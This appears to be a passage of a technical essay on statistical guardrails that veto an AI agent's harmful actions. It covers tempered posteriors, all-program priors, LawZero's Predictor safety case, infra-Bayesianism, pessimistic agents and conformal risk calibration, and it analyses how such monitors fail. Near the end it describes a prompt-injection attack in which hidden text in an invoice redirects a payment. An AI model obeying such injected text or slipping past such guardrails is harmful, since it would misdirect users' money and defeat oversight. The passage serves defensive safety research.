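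Tempering can reduce the chance of excluding the better theory from the credible set. Suppose a nightly job finishes on time 60% of the time, and there are two theories. The better one puts the on-time rate at 80% and the risk of harm from deletions at 20%, while the other puts them at 20% and 0.1%. They start with equal weights, and α is 0.024, just under 0.05 × 0.5. With the ordinary posterior, the better theory drops out of the credible set as soon as late nights outnumber on-time ones by three. This happens at some point in 30% of runs, and the harm estimate then falls from 20% to 0.1%. With the tempered posterior at η = 0.29, the better theory drops out only when late nights outnumber on-time ones by ten, which happens in 1.7% of runs.

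The drawback is that tempering eliminates the worse theory more slowly, in about 50 nights on average instead of 15. If the worse theory were the alarmist one, the guardrail would needlessly veto deletions for an extra month.

The closest published result, in *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (Dey, Martin and Williams, 2024), is about confidence sets. The method compares each candidate with a running estimate, which is refit before each new observation using only the earlier data. It raises their likelihood ratio to a power and drops the candidate once the result favors the running estimate by a factor of 20. Under the central condition, and for independent data, the best-fitting candidate is never dropped, with probability at least 95%. The method needs no prior and works for losses other than log loss. The version above, for the weights of a tempered posterior, relies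 on the same step.

*Multiple Testing in Generalized Universal Inference* (2024) describes the condition as not particularly restrictive in most applications. It may be harder to meet for a guardrail, because theories that disagree about a harm nobody has yet seen can fit the log almost equally well, and the table above shows how small η then has to be. The right η also depends on the true process, which the operator doesn't know. Dey and colleagues tune η by resampling the data. Coverage stays at the intended level in their simulations, but they have not proved that the guarantee still holds when η is tuned this way.

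A larger problem is that the guarantee concerns h(τ°), the harm probability according to a false theory. Tempering makes the guardrail unlikely to give too little weight to its best theory, but that theory may still be wrong about harm.

The guarantee also assumes that the same theory remains the best, because a theory can meet the condition only if it is the best fit for the process that generates the data. When the agent in the running example went from taking rare actions 1% of the time to 50%, the best single rate rose from 0.3% to 15%, so no η makes the condition hold for the 0.3% theory both before and after the change.

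### A little tempering helps even a correct model

With infinitely many theories, η = 1 can cause trouble even when the true theory is among them. If theory A is true in the backup example, the likelihood ratio of B to A averages exactly 1 after each deletion. A rival whose ratio stays level on average can still rise by chance, and among infinitely many rivals, there is always one whose ratio has risen. At η = 0.5, the tempered ratio shrinks by 9% per deletion on average. If every rival's ratio shrinks on average by at least some fixed percentage, their combined weight dies away however many there are.

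This is why, as Grünwald and van Ommen recount, some consistency theorems hold for any η below 1 but need extra assumptions at η = 1. Banerjee, Rao and Honnappa (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Variational Tempered Posteriors for Markov Models*, extend such results to data in which each observation depends on the one before, which resembles an agent's log more closely than independent data does. Their main bounds assume that the list of theories includes the true one. The bounds also contain a factor of 1/(1 − η), so they become useless as η approaches 1.

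### Choosing η from the data

Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing the η that would have best predicted the log tends to give a value close to 1, which leaves the regression unrepaired. In this method, we predict each outcome in the log by averaging predictions over the tempered posterior from the earlier outcomes, then choose the η with the lowest total log loss. This favors values of η that give the mixture a low log loss, but the mixture's low log loss was the source of the trouble.

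Their SafeBayes algorithm scores the expected loss from drawing a single theory at random from the tempered posterior and predicting with it, rather than the loss of the average prediction. Suppose that half the weight is on the 80% coin theory and half on the 20% theory. The average prediction is 50%, with a log loss of 0.69 whichever way the coin lands. A theory drawn at random has a loss of 0.22 half the time and 1.61 the other half, or 0.92 on average. The two scores differ only when the posterior is spread over theories that make different predictions. SafeBayes tries η = 1 and a series of smaller values, and keeps the one with the lowest total score.

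SafeBayes worked well in the regression experiments. In an introductory example with 100 data points, about half of them the "easy" points that cause the damage, it selected η ≈ 0.4 and predicted about as well as ordinary Bayesian inference trained without the easy points. Across the experiments, when the model was wrong, SafeBayes had much lower squared error than ordinary Bayes and gave much better estimates of its own accuracy. When the model was right, it was hardly worse and sometimes better. Standard alternatives, including cross-validation, also had serious problems on the same data. Grünwald and van Ommen tried four versions of SafeBayes. One was uncompetitive, and none of the other three was clearly best. They add that further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur in real data.

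Jewson describes another method, Miller and Dunson's coarsening, which conditions on the data being near the observed values instead of exactly equal to them. A slightly wrong theory can then keep its posterior weight even after a long log of observations, because the data it typically produces are still close enough to those observed.

Syring and Martin proposed coverage matching, which aims to give credible sets their stated coverage. It resamples the log many times and picks the η at which a 95% credible set contains the original estimate in 95% of the resamples. Dey and colleagues report a comparison by Wu and Martin in which only this method kept its coverage under misspecification, while the others, including SafeBayes, generally did not.

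Coverage matching can correct the Poisson interval that was too narrow for the faulty script. The script's real variance was nine times what the theories assumed. Tempering divides the posterior's variance by η, so η = 1/9 makes the interval three times wider and restores 95% coverage. But if the same guardrail also tracks the nightly job that destroys exactly one file every day, η = 1/9 also triples the width of that job's interval, which was already too wide. Jewson notes that a single η cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once.

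### Two cases that tempering leaves alone

The running example already meets the central condition at η = 1. Its theories are single harm rates, any mixture of them predicts the next action just as another single rate would, and the 0.3% theory matches the overall harm frequency exactly. Every guarantee in this section therefore holds without tempering, but the guardrail still allows rare actions that cause harm 30% of the time.

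SafeBayes would not detect the problem either. It picks a small η only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and here the posterior concentrates quickly on the wrong answer.

An operator could temper anyway. At η = 0.1, the log of 10,000 actions and 30 harms counts like 1,000 actions and 3 harms. With a uniform prior on the rate, this is what happens:

| η | Posterior average | Upper 97.5% limit |
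|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.40% | 0.9% |

The upper limit reaches the rare kind's true 30% only when η is about 0.001, which amounts to keeping ten actions out of 10,000 and relying on the prior for the rest. The limit already passes 1% at η just under 0.08, where a guardrail that used it would veto everything. The credible set's estimate passes 1% at a larger η. With the twenty theories from the earlier table and α = 0.0004, it rises from 0.5% at η = 1 to 1.3% at η = 0.1. Tempering therefore moves the guardrail from admitting all the actions to blocking all of them, without distinguishing the two kinds at any value of η.

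The other case is the fair coin with two theories that assign heads probabilities of 60% and 40%. The average in the central condition is ½ × (1.5^η + 1.5^−η), which is above 1 for every positive η, so no amount of tempering helps. Van Erven and colleagues show that the condition requires a unique best-fitting theory, apart from theories that make the same predictions. These two theories make different predictions but fit equally well.

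Tempering shrinks the swings in the odds. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 heads gave odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 without tempering, but gives only 58 to 1 at η = 0.1. However, the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so after a million tosses a lead of 1,000 is ordinary and the odds are back above 10¹⁷ to 1 even with tempering. In the version with the nightly job and the backups, the guardrail allowed deletions whenever on-time nights led by eight. At η = 0.1 it allows them when the lead reaches 76. A random walk also crosses that level infinitely often, so the verdict still keeps changing forever, though less often.

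If η shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses, the typical swing would stay the same size. The guardrail could still discard theories that fit worse, because the evidence against them grows in proportion to n. The proof above does not cover this case because it holds η fixed.

### Whether tempering improves predictions

Tempering matters less than the theory might suggest for a guardrail that vetoes on the posterior average. In *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023) prove that, for models with a few parameters and under standard conditions, the posterior mean under any fixed η behaves like the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate once there is enough data. Tempering then changes only the spread around the mean, as the posterior averages in the table above suggest.

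*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) similarly finds that once the data set is even moderately large, all values of η within any fixed positive range give almost equally good predictions, so choosing η by predictive performance is an ill-defined problem. The paper acknowledges that tempering can matter in small samples, citing Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions. A guardrail with very many theories and few recorded harms may be closer to those regressions than to a model with three parameters and thousands of observations.

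Experiments show that choosing η can be a badly defined problem. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated a small regression up to a thousand times at each of several sample sizes and compared methods for choosing η. SafeBayes settled on a constant. Bayesian cross-validation, which scores predictions on held-out points by log loss, chose an effectively infinite η in about half of the large samples when the model was right. When the model left out an important input, the chosen η fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the data counted for about the same number of observations however long the log was.

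This probably happened because the regression fixed the noise variance at 1, while the missing input raised the real variance to 2. The predictions could then become wide enough only if the posterior stayed wide, so the method stopped learning. Choosing η by its predictive score can therefore give a value that is useless for finding out which theory is best.

Ray and colleagues also tried the methods on 1988 wage records for 28,155 American men, using one fairly good model and two that each left out a term. SafeBayes, which allows no η above 1, almost always chose a value close to 1. Bayesian cross-validation chose an effectively infinite η for all three models. Neither method's η values showed which models were missing a term.

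Neural networks often predict better with η above 1 as well, and researchers dispute why. One explanation is that the labels in standard image datasets are cleaner than the likelihood assumes, so each label should get more than its normal weight. Other researchers blame unsuitable priors or training on altered copies of the same images. Even if the first explanation is right, it does not apply to a guardrail whose log omits some harms, because those labels are less reliable than the likelihood assumes. In the running example, an η above 1 would concentrate the guardrail's posterior even more tightly around 0.3%.

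## Making the set of theories broad enough to contain the truth

Tempering changes the weights on the theories but adds no new ones, so it could not separate the dangerous rare actions from the harmless common ones. A more direct remedy is to include enough theories that one of them must be true, and the harm bound would then apply again.

### A prior over all programs

One broad list contains every computer program that outputs probabilities for the next observation. Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of prior in the 1960s. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. If the world follows any rule that a computer could follow, the true theory is on the list and has a positive weight.

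That weight may be extremely small. The bound of Bengio and colleagues keeps the true theory in the credible set with 95% probability only if α is below 0.05 times the theory's prior. For a true theory of 100 bits, this means

α < 0.05 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³².

A credible set with such a low threshold can contain more than 10³¹ theories. Even 100 bits is optimistic, since that is only about 13 typed characters. A full description of a company's servers and everyone who uses them would be far longer.

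Broadening the set of theories also requires more data, but this increase is more modest. Suppose the log has ruled out every theory except A and B from the backup example, and the two start with equal weights. The risk of harm from a deletion is 0.1% under A and 20% under B. The table shows how many harmless deletions it takes to remove B from the credible set.

| Length of the true theory | α must be below | Harmless deletions until B leaves |
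|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 45 |
| 100 bits | 3.9 × 10⁻³² | 326 |
| 1,000 bits | 4.7 × 10⁻³⁰³ | 3,134 |

Each extra bit costs only about three more deletions, because B's weight also shrinks exponentially.

Theories that can't be ruled out from the log are a much bigger problem. Take a theory that is identical to A except that restarting the mail server destroys the archive. If the agent has never restarted the mail server, this theory fits the log as well as A does. If the exception takes c bits to write down, the theory's weight stays at 2⁻ᶜ times A's until someone tries a restart. Once A has most of the weight, the theory stays in the credible set if c is at most about 104. The guardrail therefore vetoes the restart, along with any other untried action that a program can single out in about 104 bits, even after millions more harmless deletions.

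The programming language also affects the prior, because it determines how long each theory is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some languages make the prior "dogmatic", with a very high weight on one particular environment. No computer can calculate the exact posterior, because no general method can determine what every program will eventually output.

### A guardrail inside the world it models

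The best-known agent built on such a prior is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that plans with all computable environments at once. AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among those the first one considers, so any analysis that assumes realizability no longer applies. Two companies that ran exact all-program guardrails on a shared server would have the same problem, because each guardrail's log would depend on what the other let through.

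Even a single agent can leave the truth outside the set of theories. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the history to be predicted. Its choices are harder to compute than any theory in its set, so the set does not contain the process that generates the history. A guardrail can avoid this problem by using theories that take the action as given and predict only what follows. But if the agent learns from vetoes and changes its plans, what follows an action also depends on the guardrail.

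A real guardrail is a finite program, so the world that contains it may still be computable. But a theory that describes the guardrail exactly has to reproduce its calculations, and the guardrail would have to evaluate that theory, along with many others, before each action. The true theory could therefore be in the guardrail's set but require too much computation to use.

### LawZero's safety case

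*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, is a safety case that relies on a list of theories roughly this broad. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, published it in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a response to the danger that AI systems trained to imitate people and optimise outcomes will develop goals of their own without anyone noticing.

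Its central component is the Predictor, Q, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The training data separate measured facts from claims, so a false claim appears only as a record that someone made it. Training never rewards the network for the effects its answers have on the world.

The unknown true distribution, P*, governs both the world and the collection of data. Q learns to approximate P_n, the posterior after n records. The theories are causal models, programs that specify how each variable arises from its causes and random noise. Every causal model has a positive prior weight, and shorter ones have more.

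The paper requires at least one of these models to be correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it gives P*. Bengio and colleagues defend this realizability assumption by pointing out that the models may use natural language, mathematics and code of any length. By the Church–Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, so every known scientific model can be written in this form. That is a good reason to expect the list to cover known science, but it is weaker support for the claim that some program describes the world exactly, because the thesis is about calculations and does not imply that the world is a calculation.

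In the paper, the Predictor's world model also includes the Predictor itself. Released predictions are variables that can affect the future, and Q learns to predict what would happen if it released a given number. A published price forecast, for example, should still be Q's forecast after traders have read it. Several numbers or none may meet this condition, so the surrounding software has to choose by explicit rules.

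### The veto rule

The designers first choose a harmful event, H. The guardrail then compares the probability of H if the system releases an answer with its probability if the system withholds it. It makes the comparison in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ g.

(The paper calls this threshold α. It is g here because it has nothing to do with the credible set's α.)

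LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and the system withholds it. The excess depends on the chance of harm without the answer. If that baseline is 1%, the excess is 3.7. If it is 29%, perhaps because the user could easily find the answer elsewhere, the excess is only 0.05, and a guardrail with g = 0.1 would release the figure.

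For rare harms, this rule can be much stricter than a fixed threshold. An answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million has an excess of 0.69, so the same guardrail would withhold it even though the risk is far below 1%. The rule also assumes that withholding is safe. When inaction carries its own risks, the threshold needs a separate analysis, according to the paper.

Q estimates an average over theories, whereas the credible set uses the highest estimate of any theory in it. Averaging makes the design less prone to over-caution, because a mail-server exception with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ adds almost nothing to the result. The drawback is that a true theory with the same weight is also almost ignored.

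### The safety theorem

The theorem covers the risk that training produces a Predictor that departs from P_n in a dangerous way. A Predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that pass its own guardrail over the whole deployment together raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering. Both probabilities come from P_n.

Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. Let E be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. Then

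probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ E × R.

After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most E × R. The overall probability is an average over bands, so it is also at most E × R. If R were one in a billion and E were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Nobody can compute R or E directly, so we have to rely on arguments that they are small. For R, the paper argues that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, and each case requires 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly approves. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the dangerous share of Predictors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper uses independence only as an illustration, and it seems a poor description of a neural network, because the same weights produce every answer and a single bad generalisation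 could cause all 10,000 errors. In an appendix, the paper replaces independence with a geometric argument, but warns that this argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

For E, the argument is that training contains no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Red-teamers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but the authors acknowledge that finding none would not prove it.

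### What P_n does not know

A Predictor that matched P_n perfectly could still be dangerous. The paper therefore adds a guardrail-adequacy condition, which requires that a deployment guarded by P_n itself raise the log-odds of H by at most A_safe. The veto rule does not ensure this, because small increases can accumulate. With g = 0.1, a hundred releases could raise the log-odds by almost 10 if their effects add up, which would take a risk of one in a million to about 2%. A developer could set a limit on the total increase and divide it among the releases, but would first have to show how the separate increases combine.

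If the adequacy condition holds, then with enough computing power, Q approaches P_n and the excess risk ends up at or below A_safe. This easier result requires no assumption about E.

Both results measure harm under P_n, and P* appears in neither. If P_n gives a real hazard a negligible probability, a Predictor that lets the hazard through is not dangerous by the paper's definition. In the running example, where every theory has a single rate, P_n would put every action's risk at about 0.3%, and a Predictor that agreed would count as honest. LawZero's much longer list of theories would include one with two rates, and the 10,000 logged actions would quickly raise its probability. But P_n could still miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave that possibility open.

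The paper relies on realizability only in its separate argument for accuracy as data and computing power grow without limit, not in its safety theorem. A misspecified list of theories therefore would not invalidate the theorem, but the theorem would not protect against the resulting errors.

### Objections the authors answer

One objection is that nobody can compute exact posteriors and real data are limited. The authors reply that safety margins and abstention can absorb approximation errors, and that such errors do not by themselves give the Predictor a goal. These margins cover the gap between Q and P_n, but not the gap between P_n and the truth.

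A broad prior also includes theories that involve a malicious agent. According to the paper, P_n can contain a model of such an agent without being one, and if the evidence supports that model, P_n will predict the agent's harms and the guardrail will become more cautious. This works for theories that describe malice correctly, but it does not address a false theory that fits all the data so far and understates one particular harm. If that theory dominated the average, the guardrail would miss the error unless it instead used a credible set that contained the truth.

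The network may also contain knowledge that its answers do not express. To address this problem, the design adds an Explainer, which proposes intermediate claims in ordinary language. Q assigns probabilities to these claims, and people can then inspect the reasoning. The authors concede that this is only a partial solution, since some internal representations may be impossible to put into words.

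Some critics might also doubt that a system without goals can compete with agents that run experiments and use tools. The paper proposes handling these tasks in separate, audited software that consults the Predictor, and leaves the safety of the resulting agents to future work.

### The charge of circularity

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the 2024 harm bound and the 2025 proposal that preceded the safety case, objects that nobody can check realizability independently. Anyone who could confirm that the list of theories is adequate would already have the assurance the bound was meant to provide.

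Nobody has to inspect a list of all programs for gaps, but whoever chooses α must still check that the list's guarantee covers the true theory, because the choice requires an upper limit on that unknown theory's length. The α computed above for 100 bits gives no guarantee if the true theory has 105. The same problem appears in the 2026 safety case as the adequacy condition, which the developer must either check or assume.

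The note's claim that there is "no graceful degradation" when realizability fails is too strong. Under the central condition, the credible set still covers the best-fitting theory, and the log-loss guarantee does not require any theory to be true. But neither result limits real harm, so the main criticism stands. Developers can still test a model without proving it adequate. The betting test described earlier can show that a harm estimate is too low, but only if some harm has already occurred.

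### Sets of probabilities

Another strategy is to replace the single probability distribution with a credal set, which is an unweighted set of distributions. (This differs from the credible set, which depends on posterior weights.) A cautious guardrail uses the highest harm probability that any distribution in the set gives.

Robust Bayesian analysis applies this idea to the prior. In the backup example, suppose theory B's prior could be anything from 10% to 90%. After sixteen harmless deletions, the harm estimates range from 0.16% to 4.2%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold vetoes the next deletion. It allows a deletion only after 24 harmless ones, compared with 14 when the prior is fixed at 50%.

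This protects against a bad prior, though it leads to ten extra deletions, but the true theory still has to be on the list. If every theory in the running example has a single harm rate, using a reasonable range of priors makes almost no difference after 10,000 actions. Allowing every possible prior doesn't help either, because whatever the log contains, some prior still puts nearly all the posterior weight on an alarmist theory that the log has not completely ruled out, so the guardrail never learns from the log.

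A credal set can also replace a theory. In the running example, one such set allows each action's risk to be anything from 0% to 30%, and to differ between actions. This replaces realizability with a weaker condition, that the true risk always lies in this range. The condition holds, so 30% is a valid upper bound on every action's risk. But a guardrail with a 1% threshold would veto every action in the log, including the 9,900 harmless ones.

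### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to let an agent learn in a world too complicated for it to model fully. The agent keeps a weighted list of hypotheses, but each hypothesis is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis can therefore describe one part of the world and leave the rest completely open. The full theory replaces credal sets with a slightly more general object.

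Instead of realizability, the approach requires that at least one hypothesis allow a set of distributions that includes the true process. That process can be far too complex for the agent to compute, which makes the approach attractive for a guardrail that is part of the world it models.

For example, a hypothesis might rule out harm from common actions while leaving the risk from rare ones open. This hypothesis is true in the running example. Its worst case is a 0% chance of harm for common actions and 100% for rare ones, so a guardrail that relied on it would admit all 9,900 harmless actions and veto the 100 rare ones. Someone still has to include a hypothesis that distinguishes common actions from rare ones. Less informative hypotheses also raise the harm estimates, because infra-Bayesianism averages the worst cases by weight. A hypothesis with a weight of 5% that ruled nothing out would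 raise every estimate to at least 5%, and the guardrail would veto everything.

The guarantees concern an agent's long-run performance. If the agent can learn the hypotheses, it eventually does about as well as the best plan for the worst case that a true hypothesis allows. The guarantees do not bound the risk of each action. Learning also generally requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which a guardrail cannot assume. Cohen and Hutter mention an earlier result of Kosoy's that handles irreversible mistakes with the help of an expert mentor, but that result requires a finite list of models that contains the true one.

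### Pessimism about untried actions

The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter plans for the worst case among its most probable world models, which together cover a share β of the posterior. The true model must still be among those the agent considers, which Cohen and Hutter regard as a harmless assumption if the agent considers all computable models.

Their safety theorem says that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an unprecedented event. Let the event be a restart of the mail server. The list contains the true model and also a copy that is identical until someone restarts the server, after which the reward is zero forever. As long as nobody has, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If β is high enough, the copy is among the models that the agent considers, and every plan with an immediate restart has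 a worst-case reward of zero. The agent does something else or lets its mentor decide. The probability that it never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (prior weight of the copy).

The copy is the same kind of theory that made the credible set overcautious. Here it provides the protection, even against events that nobody thought to define as harmful, as long as a program on the list can recognise them.

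If the true model has 100 bits and the exception adds 20, a 95% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most 3.8 × 10⁻³⁸. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If the true model's weight reached 50%, 1 − β could be as high as 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

The agent also avoids harmless novelties, so the mentor has to be the first to restart the mail server or try a new tool. The agent defers to the mentor less and less often, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long that takes, and say that no finite performance bounds are known for agents in such general environments. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

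The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

The theorem protects only against events that have not yet happened. In the running example, the log already contains 100 rare actions, so the theorem would not stop the agent from taking another.

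## Setting the veto threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration changes the guardrail's veto threshold without changing its model, unlike tempered posteriors and broader sets of theories. The operator holds back some labelled actions, works out how much harm the guardrail would have admitted among them at each threshold, and uses the results to set the threshold. The resulting guarantee requires new actions to resemble the held-back ones in a precise sense, but it doesn't require a true theory or a prior.

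### The ranking argument

The method comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, uses one part of the data to fit a model and the rest to measure the model's errors.

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a server job will take, and the operator records the size of its error on 99 finished jobs that were not used to train it. Then a 100th job arrives. If the 100 jobs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 known errors. If that error is 12 minutes, the prediction plus or minus 12 minutes contains the true time with 95% probability.

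The guarantee holds whatever algorithm produced the predictions (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*), and a bad model only makes the intervals wide.

The same ranking can limit a guardrail's miss rate. If the guardrail ranks 99 actions known to be harmful by their harm estimates, and vetoes every action whose estimate is at least as high as the fifth lowest, a new harmful action has at most a 5% chance of getting through.

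### Controlling the average harm

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to the average of any bounded loss that never grows as the rule becomes more cautious. For a guardrail that admits an action when the action's harm estimate is at most a threshold C, the loss is 1 if the action is both harmful and admitted, and 0 otherwise. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss for agents that operate a phone, with a trained model that scores each tap, swipe or text entry before the agent carries it out.

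The operator chooses a target b for the average loss, labels n held-out actions and goes through a fixed list of thresholds. The guardrail gets the highest C for which

(number of harmful held-out actions with an estimate of at most C, plus 1) / (n + 1) ≤ b.

If no threshold passes, the guardrail vetoes everything. The 1 is added to cover the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and gets through. If the n held-out actions and the next one are exchangeable, the next action's average loss is at most b.

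The proof uses a hypothetical observer who also knows the next action's label. The observer picks the highest threshold, C′, at which the plain average loss over all n + 1 actions is at most b. Since the next action's loss is at most 1, any threshold that passes the operator's test also passes the observer's, so the operator's threshold is never higher than C′ and never admits more harm. C′ does not depend on the order of the n + 1 actions. By exchangeability, each action was equally likely to come last, so the last action's expected loss at C′ equals the average over the collection, which is at most b.

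The correction is only slightly conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least b − 2/(n + 1) for independent data and losses without sudden jumps at any fixed threshold. In one of their experiments, a model marked tumours in medical images, and the target was to miss at most 10% of tumour pixels on average. With 1,000 calibration images, the model missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

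A calibrated guardrail is as permissive as its target allows, so it does not necessarily reduce harm below what an unguarded agent causes. On a benchmark of 150 harmful phone tasks, Feng and colleagues' guarded agent had a harm rate of 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for one unguarded agent. However, the guarded agent handled 80% of the tasks correctly, while the unguarded agent handled 44% correctly.

The average also covers all proposed actions, including vetoed ones, whose loss is zero. Feng and colleagues write that a 1% target keeps harmful actions to 1% of "autonomous actions", but the formula only limits them to 1% of all proposals. If a guardrail admits 100 of 1,000 proposals and 10 of the 100 cause harm, the average loss is 1%, yet 10% of the actions carried out were harmful. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses the stricter measure, the share of failures among admitted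 actions, as in a hospital contract that caps failures at 5% of the answers an AI system releases. Conformal risk control doesn't cover this share, because it can rise when a stricter threshold removes mainly harmless actions.

### The running example, calibrated

Suppose the operator labels 10,000 fresh actions with the same mix as the original log. None of the 9,900 common actions causes harm, but 30 of the 100 rare ones do. The thresholds on the list are 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%.

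The original guardrail gives every action an estimate of 0.3%. Even the highest threshold meets the 1% target, because (30 + 1)/10,001 is 0.31%, so the guardrail allows every action. The guarantee holds because the next action has a 0.3% chance of causing harm, even though the rare actions cause harm 30% of the time.

Suppose the model estimates a 0.5% chance of harm for rare actions and 0.1% for common ones. Both estimates are wrong, and the one for rare actions is too low by a factor of 60. An uncalibrated guardrail with a 1% threshold would admit every action. If the guardrail is calibrated to a target harm rate of 0.1%, the 0.5% threshold fails because it admits all 30 harmful actions. The 0.3% threshold admits only the 9,900 common actions and passes, with 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The guardrail therefore vetoes the rare actions.

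| Model's estimates | Target 1% | Target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% for every action | admit all | veto all |
| 0.5% for rare, 0.1% for common | admit all | veto rare, admit common |

The method uses only the order of the estimates, so it can correct a wrong scale but can't add distinctions missing from the model.

The guarantee holds even for a guardrail that outputs random numbers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) says that risk control holds regardless of how well the model fits. With random scores, finely spaced thresholds and a target of 0.1%, the guardrail would admit about a third of all actions, including about a third of the rare ones. On average, at most one proposed action in a thousand would be both harmful and admitted, which meets the target.

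The choice of loss matters too. An operator who instead limits the miss rate to 5% must veto every action whose estimate equals or exceeds the lowest estimate among the 30 harmful actions. The guardrail with one estimate then vetoes everything, and the guardrail with two estimates vetoes only the rare kind of action. Unlike the average harm, the miss rate can't be low merely because harmful actions are rare.

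Tied estimates need care. Feng and colleagues define the threshold as the supremum of the values that pass, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds. In the second example, every value from 0.1% up to but not including 0.5% passes, so the supremum is 0.5%. A guardrail that admits estimates up to and including 0.5% would let in every rare action and break the guarantee. Using a fixed list or admitting only estimates strictly below the supremum avoids the problem.

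### A guarantee for the threshold in use

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the average in conformal risk control is over calibration sets as well as the next action. An operator, however, has only one calibration set. Suppose that a guardrail gives every action the same estimate, the true harm rate is 1.2%, the target is 1% and there are 1,000 labelled actions. The rule admits everything if the set contains at most nine harms, which has a probability of about 24%, and otherwise vetoes everything. The average loss is about 0.3%, well within the target, but an operator whose set contains nine or fewer harms has a guardrail that lets through a 1.2% risk on every action.

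*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the chosen threshold's true average loss is at most b. For each threshold, the method computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the true average loss exceeds b. The p-value is small if the threshold admits much less harm on the calibration set than would be likely under that hypothesis. The operator can start with the strictest threshold and try progressively more permissive ones until the p-value exceeds δ.

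Testing thresholds in this order makes it unnecessary to correct for multiple tests. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches wrongly passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example with the 1.2% harm rate, an exact binomial test at δ = 5% admits everything only if the set contains at most four harms, which has a probability below 1%.

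The stronger guarantee requires more evidence. In the running example, conformal risk control would let the original guardrail admit everything at a target of 0.31%, while the binomial test would require a target of about 0.41% to do the same. *Learn then Test* also assumes independent, identically distributed data, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

In return, the tests don't require the loss to fall as the rule becomes stricter, so an operator can use them to limit the share of harmful actions among those admitted. They can also compare settings that have no natural order. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies risk control to guardrails made from a general-purpose language model and a prompt. If such a guardrail gives no numerical score, it has no threshold to adjust, so the operator calibrates the choice of prompt instead.

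### Averages over unequal groups

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, calculate how high a group's average loss can be when the overall average meets its target. A group that makes up a share p of all cases contributes p times its average loss to the overall average, so an overall target of b limits the group's average loss only to b/p. The rare actions in the running example make up 1% of all cases, so a 1% target allows their average loss to reach 100%.

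The application is an agent that makes tool calls with several fields. The agent might read the amount to pay from an emailed invoice that also contains hidden text meant to redirect the payment to another account. An email can properly influence the text of a reply, but it should not determine where money goes. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks, a guardrail calibrated to a 10% target over all fields had an overall violation rate of 2.9%, but it let through every attacked field that set an action's destination.

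Rahman and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each role that a field can play, such as destination, credential or content. The same approach works in the running example, even if the model gives every action a 0.3% chance of harm, because the operator's list of groups separates rare actions from common ones. The rare group's result is (30 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 31%, which exceeds the 1% target, so the guardrail vetoes all rare actions. The common group meets the target with 1/9,901, or about 0.01%.

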